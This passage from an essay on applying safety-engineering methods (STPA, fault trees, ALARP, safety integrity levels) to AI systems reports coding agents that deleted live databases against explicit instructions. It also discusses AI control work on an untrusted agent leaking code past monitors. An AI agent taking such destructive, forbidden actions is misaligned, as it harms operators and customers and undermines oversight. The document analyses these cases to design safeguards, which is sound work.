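| Users | Pupils, often alone and at night; teachers who read the reports | Doctors and nurses with training; the IT staff who set its permissions |
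| Others at risk | Classmates and families whom pupils mention | Patients, who never use it |
| Losses | A child comes to harm after a conversation; a child's private data leaks; pupils stop learning | A patient dies or suffers injury; records leak, change or disappear; the hospital cannot treat people because the records are down |
| Inside the boundary | The model, its tutoring instructions, the filters, the app, the staff who answer alerts | The model, its link to the records, its permissions, the clinicians who approve orders, the log, the paper backup |
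| Outside the boundary | Homes, schools, the developer that supplies the model | Incoming letters and emails, attackers, other hospitals, the developer that supplies the model |

Suppose the model confuses micrograms with milligrams once in 10,000 answers. A pupil using the homework helper would occasionally lose a mark. A hospital using the agent to prepare 5,000 drug orders a day would get one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand about every two days. Whether a patient dies depends on what else is inside the system boundary. A pharmacist who checks every order will probably catch most of the errors, but if the agent can send orders directly to the dispensing machine, nobody will see them in time.

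The hospital and the school have different hazards, not just different levels of danger. A model that refuses to discuss lethal doses may protect a pupil in distress, but the same refusal could delay a doctor treating an overdose. Hospital staff can rely on colleagues and training, unlike a lonely thirteen-year-old. But an attacker who hides instructions in a referral letter could use the hospital agent to steal records, while a homework helper with no access to anything offers an attacker very little.

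Each customer also has to decide how to treat the model it bought. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through the example of RobotCorp, a company that uses Gemini 2.5 to write and submit software changes. RobotCorp defines its system as the model as it has configured it, the surrounding software and a set of permissions. It leaves out the base model as supplied, the internet and the law, which its argument relies on but does not assure. This boundary is sensible because a customer can control permissions but cannot inspect the model's training, though it means RobotCorp has to trust the component it understands least.

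### A model with no fixed use

The developer of the model has a harder task than either customer because it doesn't know about the school or the hospital when it trains the model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difficulty. In their outline of safety engineering, the first five of eight steps are to describe the environment, state what the system should do, analyze the hazards, write safety requirements and confirm that these cover the hazards. They say that application developers have to carry out these steps for a general model.

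McDermid and colleagues, who work on assurance at the University of York, call the traditional approach "downstream" safety because engineers assess a product where people use it. They call the AI companies' approach, which tests the model itself, "upstream" safety. Upstream assessors consider a wider range of harms than traditional safety engineers do, including election manipulation, and work much faster. Downstream engineers trace how particular faults cause particular harms, but McDermid and colleagues knew of no proposal for a science underlying upstream assessment.

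Context changes the meaning of the upstream results. One of DeepMind's thresholds concerned a model that could acquire resources to run more copies of itself. McDermid and colleagues point out that the extra copies might search for signs of cancer or produce pictures of cats. Similarly, in some tests, attackers who try to talk a model out of its restrictions succeed in tens of percent of attempts, while a traditional engineer might allow one unsafe failure in a million hours. Whether that gap is dangerous depends on what the model is connected to.

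The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier analyze a part without a fixed use as a "safety element out of context". One of the three York authors advised on an electric motor analyzed this way. The work was difficult because the engineers had to analyze every arrangement a car might have, such as one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle plus one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. A language model would be harder to analyze this way because nobody could list all its uses, whereas the motor had only a handful of arrangements.

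Khlaaf proposes assessing each deployment separately. This works well for the hospital, which can name its users and forbid all other use. It works badly for a public chatbot, because the same person may ask it about homework and then about chest pain. It also misses harm that builds up across many deployments. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale, and McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed at once in the same way. A hospital's assessors have no reason to consider either problem, and they can do nothing if someone steals the model from its developer.

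Alternatively, the developer can assess the model for the worst credible use, much as nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand the largest credible tsunami. Companies take this approach in their frameworks when they assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The setting matters little for that danger, since a weapon recipe is as harmful from a homework helper as from a laboratory assistant. But ruling out the worst use of a model does not rule out lesser harms. A wall that stops the largest wave also stops smaller ones, whereas a model that can't help a terrorist may still misread a dose. Bloomfield and Rushby also objected that the companies never explained, in their 2024 Seoul pledges, how they had chosen their worst cases. They recommended working through representative, everyday uses as well.

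McDermid and colleagues prefer to divide the work between the developer, which argues that its general model has adequate guardrails, and the builder of each application, which uses that argument in its own, wider safety case. Regulators would divide their work similarly. A maritime authority, for example, would judge an AI that plans voyages, while a national AI regulator would handle chatbots that the public uses directly and dangers that cross sectors.

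This is the most promising answer, because it makes each danger the responsibility of someone who can act on it. But it depends on what the developer tells the customer. The hospital needs to know how the model tends to go wrong with drug names and units, which a report on biological weapons doesn't cover. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers describe general classes of error for customers to interpret in their own setting, but they call the idea speculative.

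The division of responsibility is also unclear in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms such as Google and Microsoft both develop models and provide them to customers, and that customers who retrain a model become, in a sense, developers. The paper found little guidance on where to draw the boundary in such cases, and no standard way to list what a system depends on or who is responsible for each dependency. A hospital that assessed its agent in March may therefore have no agreed way to check whether the assessment still holds after the developer updates the model in April.

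## Finding the hazards

Once engineers have defined a system's boundary and listed the losses, they look for the states that could lead to those losses. They use written procedures because people working without them tend to list the accidents they have already heard of. Some procedures start from a list of parts and others from a single imagined disaster, and the starting point largely determines what the engineers overlook.

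### A coding agent with access to live data

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had ignored instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked, Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, but the company recovered its data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

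Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he complained that Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the agent's access token also worked outside the test environment. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in July 2025, in which an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything.

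Suppose a similar company, which stores bookings for rental shops, adds a human approver. Engineers give the agent tasks such as removing duplicate bookings. The agent writes a database command, and the approver sees it on a screen next to the agent's one-line explanation. She can approve it, reject it, or approve all commands of that type for the rest of the day. She can also press a button to stop the agent. The company backs up the database every night.

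### Parts, deviations and causes

An engineer using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the booking company would list its parts, such as the disk, the network and the nightly backup job. She would soon notice that the backup job could stop without anyone knowing until the company needed a backup. But because she examines each part separately, she tends to miss accidents in which every part works. A diagram in slides from INCOSE, a professional association of systems engineers, assigns FMEA to cases that are unreliable but harmless, and STPA to cases that are dangerous although nothing failed. This division is too simple, since a dead backup job is both unreliable and dangerous.

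Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team goes through the design one section at a time and combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow and temperature. For "more flow" into a reactor, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next. For the booking database, "more" might suggest a command that deletes more records than intended, and "reverse" might suggest restoring last week's backup over this week's bookings. The guide words help a team imagine hazards, but they work less well where nobody has specified the correct value to deviate from. For example, no document states how many records a coding agent should delete. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed a coding agent inside an AI laboratory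 and decided against HAZOP partly for this reason.

In a fault tree, the analyst puts one accident at the top and works backward through its possible causes. She joins causes with AND if the accident requires all of them and with OR if any one is enough. She can add probabilities to the tree, which makes fault trees popular with regulators. She will miss any accident she did not think to put at the top.

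In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace the limits of these methods to their assumptions. Analysts using FMEA assume that they can understand a system by studying its components separately. Those using fault trees or HAZOP assume that accidents are chains of events, as when moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal until the tank bursts. Engineers can break such a chain with a coating or a thicker wall. These assumptions fail in accidents where every part works, as at the English chemical plant. They also failed on ferries in Washington state, where anti-theft devices disabled rental cars because the cars were moving with their engines off.

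### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that Leveson and her MIT colleague John Thomas teach for such cases. It is based on STAMP, her model of accidents as failures of control, and has four steps.

The analysts first write down the losses and hazards. Two losses will do for the booking company:

- L1: The company permanently loses customers' bookings.
- L2: Customers cannot do business for a day or more.

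For the handbook, a hazard counts if it would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. It must describe the system as a whole, so "the approver is distracted" doesn't qualify, because that is a possible cause. The company might list these:

- H1: The live database lacks bookings it should have, or holds wrong ones.
- H2: Customers cannot reach the live database.

The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the live database must hold every booking that customers have made". They keep H1 on the list even though the company has backups, because in the worst case the backups don't work.

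In the second step they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can direct whom and who learns what. The head of engineering is at the top. She decides which commands need approval and hears about incidents afterward. The approver is below her, sees the agent's commands and explanations, and can approve, reject or stop. The agent is below the approver. It sends commands to the database, at the bottom, and gets back results and error messages. Leveson and Thomas remark that drawing the diagram sometimes makes a flaw obvious, and here it does. The approver decides what happens to the database but receives no information from it, so everything she knows about it comes from the agent she is supposed to check.

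The third step is to find unsafe control actions. For each action in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. Someone may fail to take the action when it is needed, take it when it does harm, take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

| Control action | Not taken | Taken | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
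| Agent changes records | Agent does not undo a change that failed halfway (H1) | Agent deletes bookings that customers still need (H1) | Agent deletes the old table before it has finished copying it (H1) | Agent locks the bookings for so long that customers cannot use them (H2) |
| Approver approves a command | Approver does not approve an urgent repair while customers are locked out (H2) | Approver approves a deletion on the live database when the task concerned the test copy (H1) | Approver approves a deletion two hours later, when new bookings have arrived among the records (H1) | Approver leaves a blanket approval open after the task has ended (H1) |
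| Approver stops the agent | Approver does not stop the agent while it is deleting the wrong records (H1) | Approver stops the agent when it has moved half the bookings to a new table (H1) | Approver stops the agent after the records are gone (H1) | Does not apply, since pressing the button is a single act |

A refusal can leave customers locked out, and the stop button can split the bookings between two tables, even though people usually think of both as safe choices. Leveson and Thomas correctly call the four categories provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make an action dangerous, such as new bookings arriving while the approver is at lunch.

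In the last step, the analysts explain how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the approver might allow a deletion on the live database when the task concerned the test copy. She thinks the command will run on the test copy because the agent's explanation mentions it and her screen doesn't show the destination. The agent has read the wrong configuration file, and its password opens both databases. Analysts must also consider correct actions that don't have the intended effect. The approver might press the stop button in time and halt the agent, but the database still carries out a deletion it has already received.

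The explanations lead to safety requirements:

1. The approval screen must show which database a command will change and how many records it will affect, and must get this information from the database itself.
2. The password that an agent uses for test work must not open the live database.
3. An approval must lapse when the task ends, or when the records change after the approver has seen them.
4. The database must carry out a change in several steps either completely or not at all.
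5. The stop button must halt the database's work as well as the agent's.
6. If customers are locked out and the approver does not answer within a set time, the request must go to a second approver.

All of these requirements can be met without a better model. Anyone who has read about PocketOS could write the second without a special method, but the third and sixth follow fairly directly from the table. Each requirement also traces back to a specific unsafe action, so an engineer who wants to drop one a year later can look up why it is there.

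Something other than the agent still needs to enforce the requirements, because the agent might ignore them, as the PocketOS agent ignored its instructions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA's steps to find hazards in an agent's actions. In its example, a calendar agent that asks a colleague to move a meeting could reveal that its user has an appointment at a clinic. The paper turns the resulting requirements into rules that a program outside the agent would check before every action. The rules forbid some actions, require others, allow harmless ones without approval, and send only doubtful ones to a person. Limiting the requests matters because people who receive too many get used to clicking "yes". If the agent sends the approver 100,000 commands a year, she gets about 400 each working day and will not read them all.

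Doshi and colleagues checked a mathematical model of the calendar agent with a tool that tries every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. The tool quickly found leaks of private data without the rules and found none with them. They had not yet built the program. The guarantee holds only if someone has correctly labeled which data are private. They restricted the approach to single-task agents because they found it hard to state precise requirements for a general-purpose one.

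### A fault tree for the same database

An analyst who prefers fault trees might put L1, the permanent loss of bookings, at the top. The loss happens only if something destroys the live records AND the company can't restore them from the backup. The records are destroyed if the disk fails OR if the agent writes a wrong deletion AND the approver lets it through.

With invented figures, suppose that the agent writes 100,000 commands a year and one in 10,000 is a wrong deletion, which makes ten a year. The approver misses one in 20 of those, so one gets through every two years. The disk fails once in 50 years, and one attempt in 100 to restore the backup fails. The expected number of permanent losses per year is then

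(100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 + 0.02) × 0.01 = 0.0052,

or about one in 190 years. The tree also shows where to spend money. Wrong deletions contribute 0.5 a year and disk failures only 0.02, so a better disk would hardly help.

Yet the tree omits several dangers in the table of unsafe control actions. A deletion can be correct when the agent writes it and when the approver reads it, but still destroy new bookings when it runs two hours later. That does not fit well under either a wrong deletion or a missed one. The tree also omits the careful approver who presses the stop button halfway through a transfer. It could not include the urgent repair that nobody approved, because that leads to L2 and the analyst put L1 at the top. She could add the first two dangers once she had thought of them, but nothing in the method would have prompted her to think of them.

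The figures are also less reliable than they look. The approver's miss rate, given as one in 20, will be higher after 400 requests than after ten, and it may be affected by the agent's explanation, which the approver reads before judging its command. At PocketOS the chance that the backup would fail was far higher than one in 100, because the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with the older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, they write, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. Leveson and Thomas are the method's main proponents, and their handbook refers readers to presentations at their own MIT workshops. Still, hiding a real accident from the analysts is a good test. *Generating Executable Software Requirements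 Through Hazard Analysis* mentions a blind study of this kind for the Electric Power Research Institute, in which analysts applied several methods to a cooling system. No such test appears to have been published for an AI system.

### Threat models and capability tests

Frontier AI laboratories look for dangers mostly through threat modeling. Specialists in a field such as biology or computer security describe who might use a model to cause a catastrophe and what steps that person would have to take. Evaluators then test whether the model can help with the difficult steps. The specialists mostly do their part in workshops and discussions, without the systematic method that *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found missing from the frameworks.

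Threat modelers start with an attacker or a catastrophe, whereas STPA analysts start with the people and machines that are supposed to keep a system under control. Threat modeling works better for dangers such as biological weapons, where the important facts are what a malicious person lacks and whether the AI model can supply it. A diagram of the company's chain of command would add little to that analysis. Threat modeling also keeps attention on the worst outcomes.

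For the booking company, threat modeling followed by capability tests would reveal little. Deleting a database takes one short command, so a model can do it long before it reaches any capability threshold. The laboratory doesn't test the passwords, screens, backups and single tired approver that determine whether customers lose their bookings.

Threat models can also support numerical estimates in some fields. Carlucci and colleagues cite work on cyberattacks by the organization SaferAI, which divides an attack into steps from a standard public catalog and assigns each a probability using decades of records about real attackers. They conclude that this method can't yet work for loss of control, where people can no longer constrain, undo or stop what an AI system does. There is no agreed list of steps, no such catastrophe has happened, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature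 to supply the probabilities.

### Trying STPA on frontier AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius applies the method to a published sketch of a safety argument. In the scenario, an AI company lets an agent that may not be trustworthy do research on confidential code, and the danger is that the agent will leak the code outside the company. The safeguards include monitoring programs, a human auditor and a team that can shut the agent down. They belong to an approach called AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it.

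Mylius drew the control structure for the whole company but analyzed only one of the six losses he listed, the theft of intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards. He worked out the causes of four unsafe control actions, such as a team delaying a shutdown after an attempted theft. Tests of the model alone would not have found these causes. Some combined a technical weakness with a human one, others arose even though every process worked as designed, and others lay in the organization itself, such as the pressure to finish research.

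He concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods "may" miss, and he is right to be cautious. He did not give the same scenario to a workshop of experts, so nobody knows which of his causes they would have found. He also assumed that a threat model had already supplied the list of hazards. His study therefore suggests that STPA can explain how a known danger might come about, but it doesn't show that the method would reveal a danger the laboratories' experts had overlooked.

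The evidence on how much effort STPA takes is also indirect. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied it to the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose repair "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is little staff time for a frontier laboratory, but the trial concerned ordinary software, and people can easily overestimate how many incidents a repair would have prevented. Mylius recommends that a laboratory assign one or two people to a single threat model, give them a few weeks to learn the method, record the hours they spend, and compare their results with those of its current techniques. A laboratory has enough staff to run such a trial many times over, and the result would resolve more of the uncertainty than another paper would.

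In December 2025, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues published *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which addresses the last step, where analysts have to think of causes. They considered how AI in particular could undermine each part of a simple control loop, in which people supervise a system containing an AI while it operates, and collected the answers in a table of prompts. One row concerns supervisors who lack adequate safety constraints because AI development has outpaced regulation. Others concern supervisors who process information more slowly than the system does, or whose picture of it is outdated because it keeps changing. Engineers are meant to read the table from effect to cause, while policymakers can read it from cause to effect to see which harms a given property of AI could contribute to.

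Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it easy to apply, and many rows were relevant. But because they tested their own table on a case they invented, the test can show only that it is usable. They acknowledge that they did not compare it with other methods. The table also uses a placeholder for the hazard, "System safety constraint X not met", so users have to know their hazards before they begin. The study excludes groups of agents, systems that improve themselves and systems with no single controller, the cases that worry many AI safety researchers most.

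Barrett and colleagues give a good answer to the objection that drawing a control structure for a superintelligence is pointless because nobody could control it. They say the drawing might still be useful if it shows designers that they cannot control the system and so should not build it.

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues went further and analyzed how a typical frontier laboratory uses a coding agent internally. They reconstructed the setting from public documents, and it resembles the booking company on a much larger scale. Using STPA, they identified six losses, eight hazards and three controllers (the safety team, the software engineers and the agent). In one unsafe action they discuss, the safety team stops the agent only after it has done damage, because the warning arrives late or the team takes too long to decide. This is the "wrong time" entry for the stop button in the table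 above.

They combined STPA with two related methods:

- STECA, or Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, treats a planning document as a sketch of a control structure and looks for gaps in it. The researchers used it on the laboratories' published frameworks, system cards and related regulations, and found about 50 items that were incomplete or inconsistent. No named role, for example, was responsible for pausing or restricting an agent. The documents named someone who could widen the use of a model, but nobody who could narrow it.
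- FRAM, or the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident although nothing breaks. A laboratory might upgrade its model overnight, for instance, and keep oversight procedures that it had adjusted to the old one.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have settled internally what its public documents leave out. Someone at each laboratory presumably knows who can pause an agent, but an outsider can't check that, and an emergency is a bad time to decide who has the authority to stop something. The FRAM results are the least certain because the method is designed for observing how people actually work, and the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. FRAM also assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best, which would not be true of a deceptive model.

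*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to systems trained with reinforcement learning. STPA's steps refer to parts that engineers have designed, and the paper reinterprets them for behavior that a system has learned. None of these studies compares STPA with expert threat modeling on the same AI system, and no other published study seems to either.

### Objections to STPA

Carlucci and colleagues concede that other people working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They reply that all qualitative safety methods depend on judgment, and that STPA at least records those judgments so that others can check them. This is a fair answer to a reader who disagrees with an entry, but it helps less when an entry is missing. For example, the analysis of the booking company lists no loss for leaked customer data. The later steps trace everything to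 a listed loss, so the analysts would find a possible leak only by chance.

The results of STPA depend on who does the analysis, though more structure can reduce this dependence. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal procedure for the last step, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers see which kinds of cause the analysts have skipped. Expert workshops depend just as much on their members and usually leave less of a record of the analysis.

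A more practical worry is how much work the method takes. Even the booking company, with three control actions, needed a table of twelve cells. Mylius numbers his control actions up to at least 24, which makes 96 cells before anyone starts on causes. Carlucci and colleagues kept their model coarse because a full one would have been too dense to use. Mylius replies that analysts can begin with the worst losses and reuse much of the work on the next system. He also argues that language models could do part of the work, because the method divides the analysis into small, well-defined tasks.

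Carlucci and colleagues used language models to propose causes and warned that this can skew what the analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses the same concern by applying STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model and a report released with unresolved errors. A laboratory that used its own model to look for that model's hazards would have a further reason to check the work.

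STPA also produces no probabilities. Mylius answers that for events without precedent, expert judgment may be the best available. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank their findings, because estimates made from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". The fault tree for the booking database illustrates this problem, since its estimate of one loss in 190 years rests entirely on made-up figures.

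A company with 96 cells to deal with still has to decide where to start. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they lead to, which works when some losses are more serious than others. It works badly for the booking company, where nine of the eleven unsafe actions lead to the same hazard. In such a case, it probably makes sense to start with the easiest fixes. For example, the company could and should separate the test password from the live one immediately, without needing to know the probability of an accident.

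## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Deciding whether to adopt an expensive safety measure is harder than deciding whether to require a separate password, and deciding when a company may stop adding measures is harder still. In the older industries, someone decides this by setting a risk tolerance, the level of risk they are willing to accept, ideally before anyone has estimated the actual risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that once a company knows its estimated risk, it has strong incentives to find that risk acceptable.

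How much risk is acceptable can't be calculated. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who gets the benefits. By one judgment they mention, people find being killed by a self-driving car 100 times less tolerable than being killed by a human driver. The former ExxonMobil engineer writing for MIRI estimates, very roughly, that the highest risk the industry routinely accepts from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on each mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100. Astronauts choose to fly knowing the odds, but people who live beside a refinery may not have chosen their risk.

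### One in a billion per flight hour

American guidance from 1988 states that a failure which would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The figure goes back to accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their technical systems caused about a tenth of those, so regulators aimed for no more than one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, as the aviation training company Sassofia (2024) explains, and gave each an equal share:

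10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The current version of the guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, defines the probability as an average per flight hour. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the failure over the life of all aircraft of a type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours in total, the expected number of failures of each catastrophic kind may be at most 0.05.

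The FAA introduced such numbers in 1982, when aircraft were becoming too complex for simpler rules, and meant them to supplement engineering judgment. It kept one of the simpler rules, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer can't excuse a dangerous part by calculating that it almost never breaks. The FAA doesn't ask for a probability where it thinks nobody could estimate one. For example, so many things can lead to an emergency evacuation that it requires particular design features for some escape equipment instead.

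### The British limits and ALARP

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in rare cases, and those in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable". Risks in the middle region are tolerable for the sake of the benefits only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

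| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable if the yearly risk of death is above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable if it is below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, a rate far below the limit for workers. Most of the practical effect therefore comes from ALARP, which requires an operator to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

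HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, shows how to do the arithmetic. Suppose that a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 50 people, and that a new valve would halve it. Over 20 years the valve would save

50 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = 0.05 lives.

The guidance valued one life saved in this statistical sense at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is £82,500. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require the operator to spend more than that. ALARP does, and the required spending rises as the risk gets closer to the unacceptable region. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum of ten times the benefit, which would be £825,000 here, but also says that nobody had settled how the multiple should rise with the risk.

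The ALARP principle requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", even if they already meet the limits. But Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and say it stifles innovation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is moving its framework to web pages but does not intend to change the principles.

### From 50 deaths to 5,000

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people a single accident kills. A thousand separate deaths and one explosion that kills a thousand people can involve the same risk for each individual, but society reacts to them very differently. HSE therefore also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

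The number comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside a cluster of industrial installations. Parliament received reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE then turned that judgment into a general limit. The criterion is therefore based on a political decision about one place, not on a theory of how much a life is worth.

It is possible to extend the limit to larger accidents by holding the expected number of deaths constant. If F(N) is the highest tolerable frequency of an accident that kills N or more people, the rule is

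N × F(N) = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year.

For 5,000 deaths this gives F = 0.01 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 500,000 a year. HSE's inspectors made the same assumption when they extended the criterion to other numbers of deaths. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the rule is a straight line with a slope of −1.

For an AI model, the result is only an illustration. HSE writes that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A model used in every country has no site and no surrounding population. It is also unclear whether the limit would apply to each company or to all of them together. If ten companies each had a 1 in 500,000 chance per year of causing such a disaster, the world would face a chance of about 1 in 50,000 per year. Even for industrial sites, HSE did not treat the criterion as a strict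 limit. It once estimated that about 50 of roughly 1,400 major chemical sites exceeded it, and its policy at the time was not to force companies to reduce a risk that was too high only by this measure.

Some people think the line should fall faster, because one disaster with 5,000 deaths does more harm than 100 accidents with 50 deaths each. It can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and destroy trust in an industry or a government. With a slope of −2, the limit for 5,000 deaths would be 1 in 50 million a year. TÜV's *Societal risk criteria* notes that a steep line favors designs with less potential for very large accidents, and that regulators' lines vary widely. Opponents argue that a steeper line gives a death more weight if it happens in a larger accident, and could draw money away from preventing ordinary accidents that kill more people in total. HSE's guidance reported that research had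 questioned adding this extra weight to the calculation, and HSE preferred to use the expected number of deaths.

### Safety integrity levels and AI Safety Levels

An engineer who knows the tolerable risk of a whole plant still has to decide how reliable each safeguard must be. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) for this. Each level is a range of failure rates for a safety function, such as shutting off the fuel when the pressure gets too high. There are separate ranges for functions that a plant needs once a year or less and for those it needs more often or all the time. The software company itemis gives the figures in its glossary:

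| Level | Chance of failure each time, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if often or always needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose that pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once in ten years, and that the owner will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutoff can then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 3. The required level depends on the tolerable risk, which IEC 61508 doesn't set. Omron, a maker of automation equipment, explains that the standard doesn't specify which level a particular application needs.

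Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) look similar to safety integrity levels (SILs). Both are numbered, and a higher ASL means stricter precautions, just as a higher SIL calls for more rigorous development. In the 2023 policy, ASLs described both models and precautions, but by March 2025 they were only sets of measures for training and deploying a model safely. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 applied once a model passed certain capability thresholds related to weapons or to automating AI research.

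The comparison fails on the main point, because a SIL limits how often a safeguard may fail and an ASL does not. ASL-3 requires stronger protection against misuse than ASL-2 but does not specify whether that protection may fail once in ten attempts or once in 10,000. The boiler's owner started from a tolerable risk, while Anthropic starts from what the model can do.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a single safety function, whereas an AI Safety Level (ASL) covers all the protections around a model. A model under ASL-3 may well be more dangerous than one under ASL-2, since its abilities may have grown more than its safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged basing the ASLs on biosafety levels, which also prescribe precautions without giving a failure rate. Anyone who reads an ASL number as a measure of remaining risk is therefore misreading the scale.

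### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds that specify when a company should add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year try to use a model to build a weapon, and that the model's help raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. Without safeguards, the model would cause one extra success every ten years on average. Safeguards that stop 90 percent of the attempts would reduce this to one every 100 years, and safeguards that stop 99 percent would reduce it to one every 1,000 years. A framework that requires "adequate" safeguards without setting a limit on the remaining risk could accept either.

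Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe an alternative called a risk threshold, which states the unacceptable level of risk directly. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the point at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define this point by capabilities, by estimated risk or in other ways, and their published frameworks mostly used capabilities. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do.

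Risk thresholds measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so a company can see whether it is spending heavily to prevent biological attacks while neglecting cyberattacks. They also leave developers free to find better safeguards. They could also show that some capability thresholds are too strict, since Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and less often how likely that was.

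The objections to numerical risk limits are also serious. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much. It would then model how a capability could lead to harm, and set its capability thresholds where the estimated risk would exceed that limit. Daily decisions would still depend mainly on capability tests. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge which requirements all plants need. Koessler and colleagues add that governments are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

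This is a sensible division of labor, but a company could easily publish its capability thresholds without its risk threshold. Outsiders would then have no way to check whether the capability thresholds follow from the risk threshold.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

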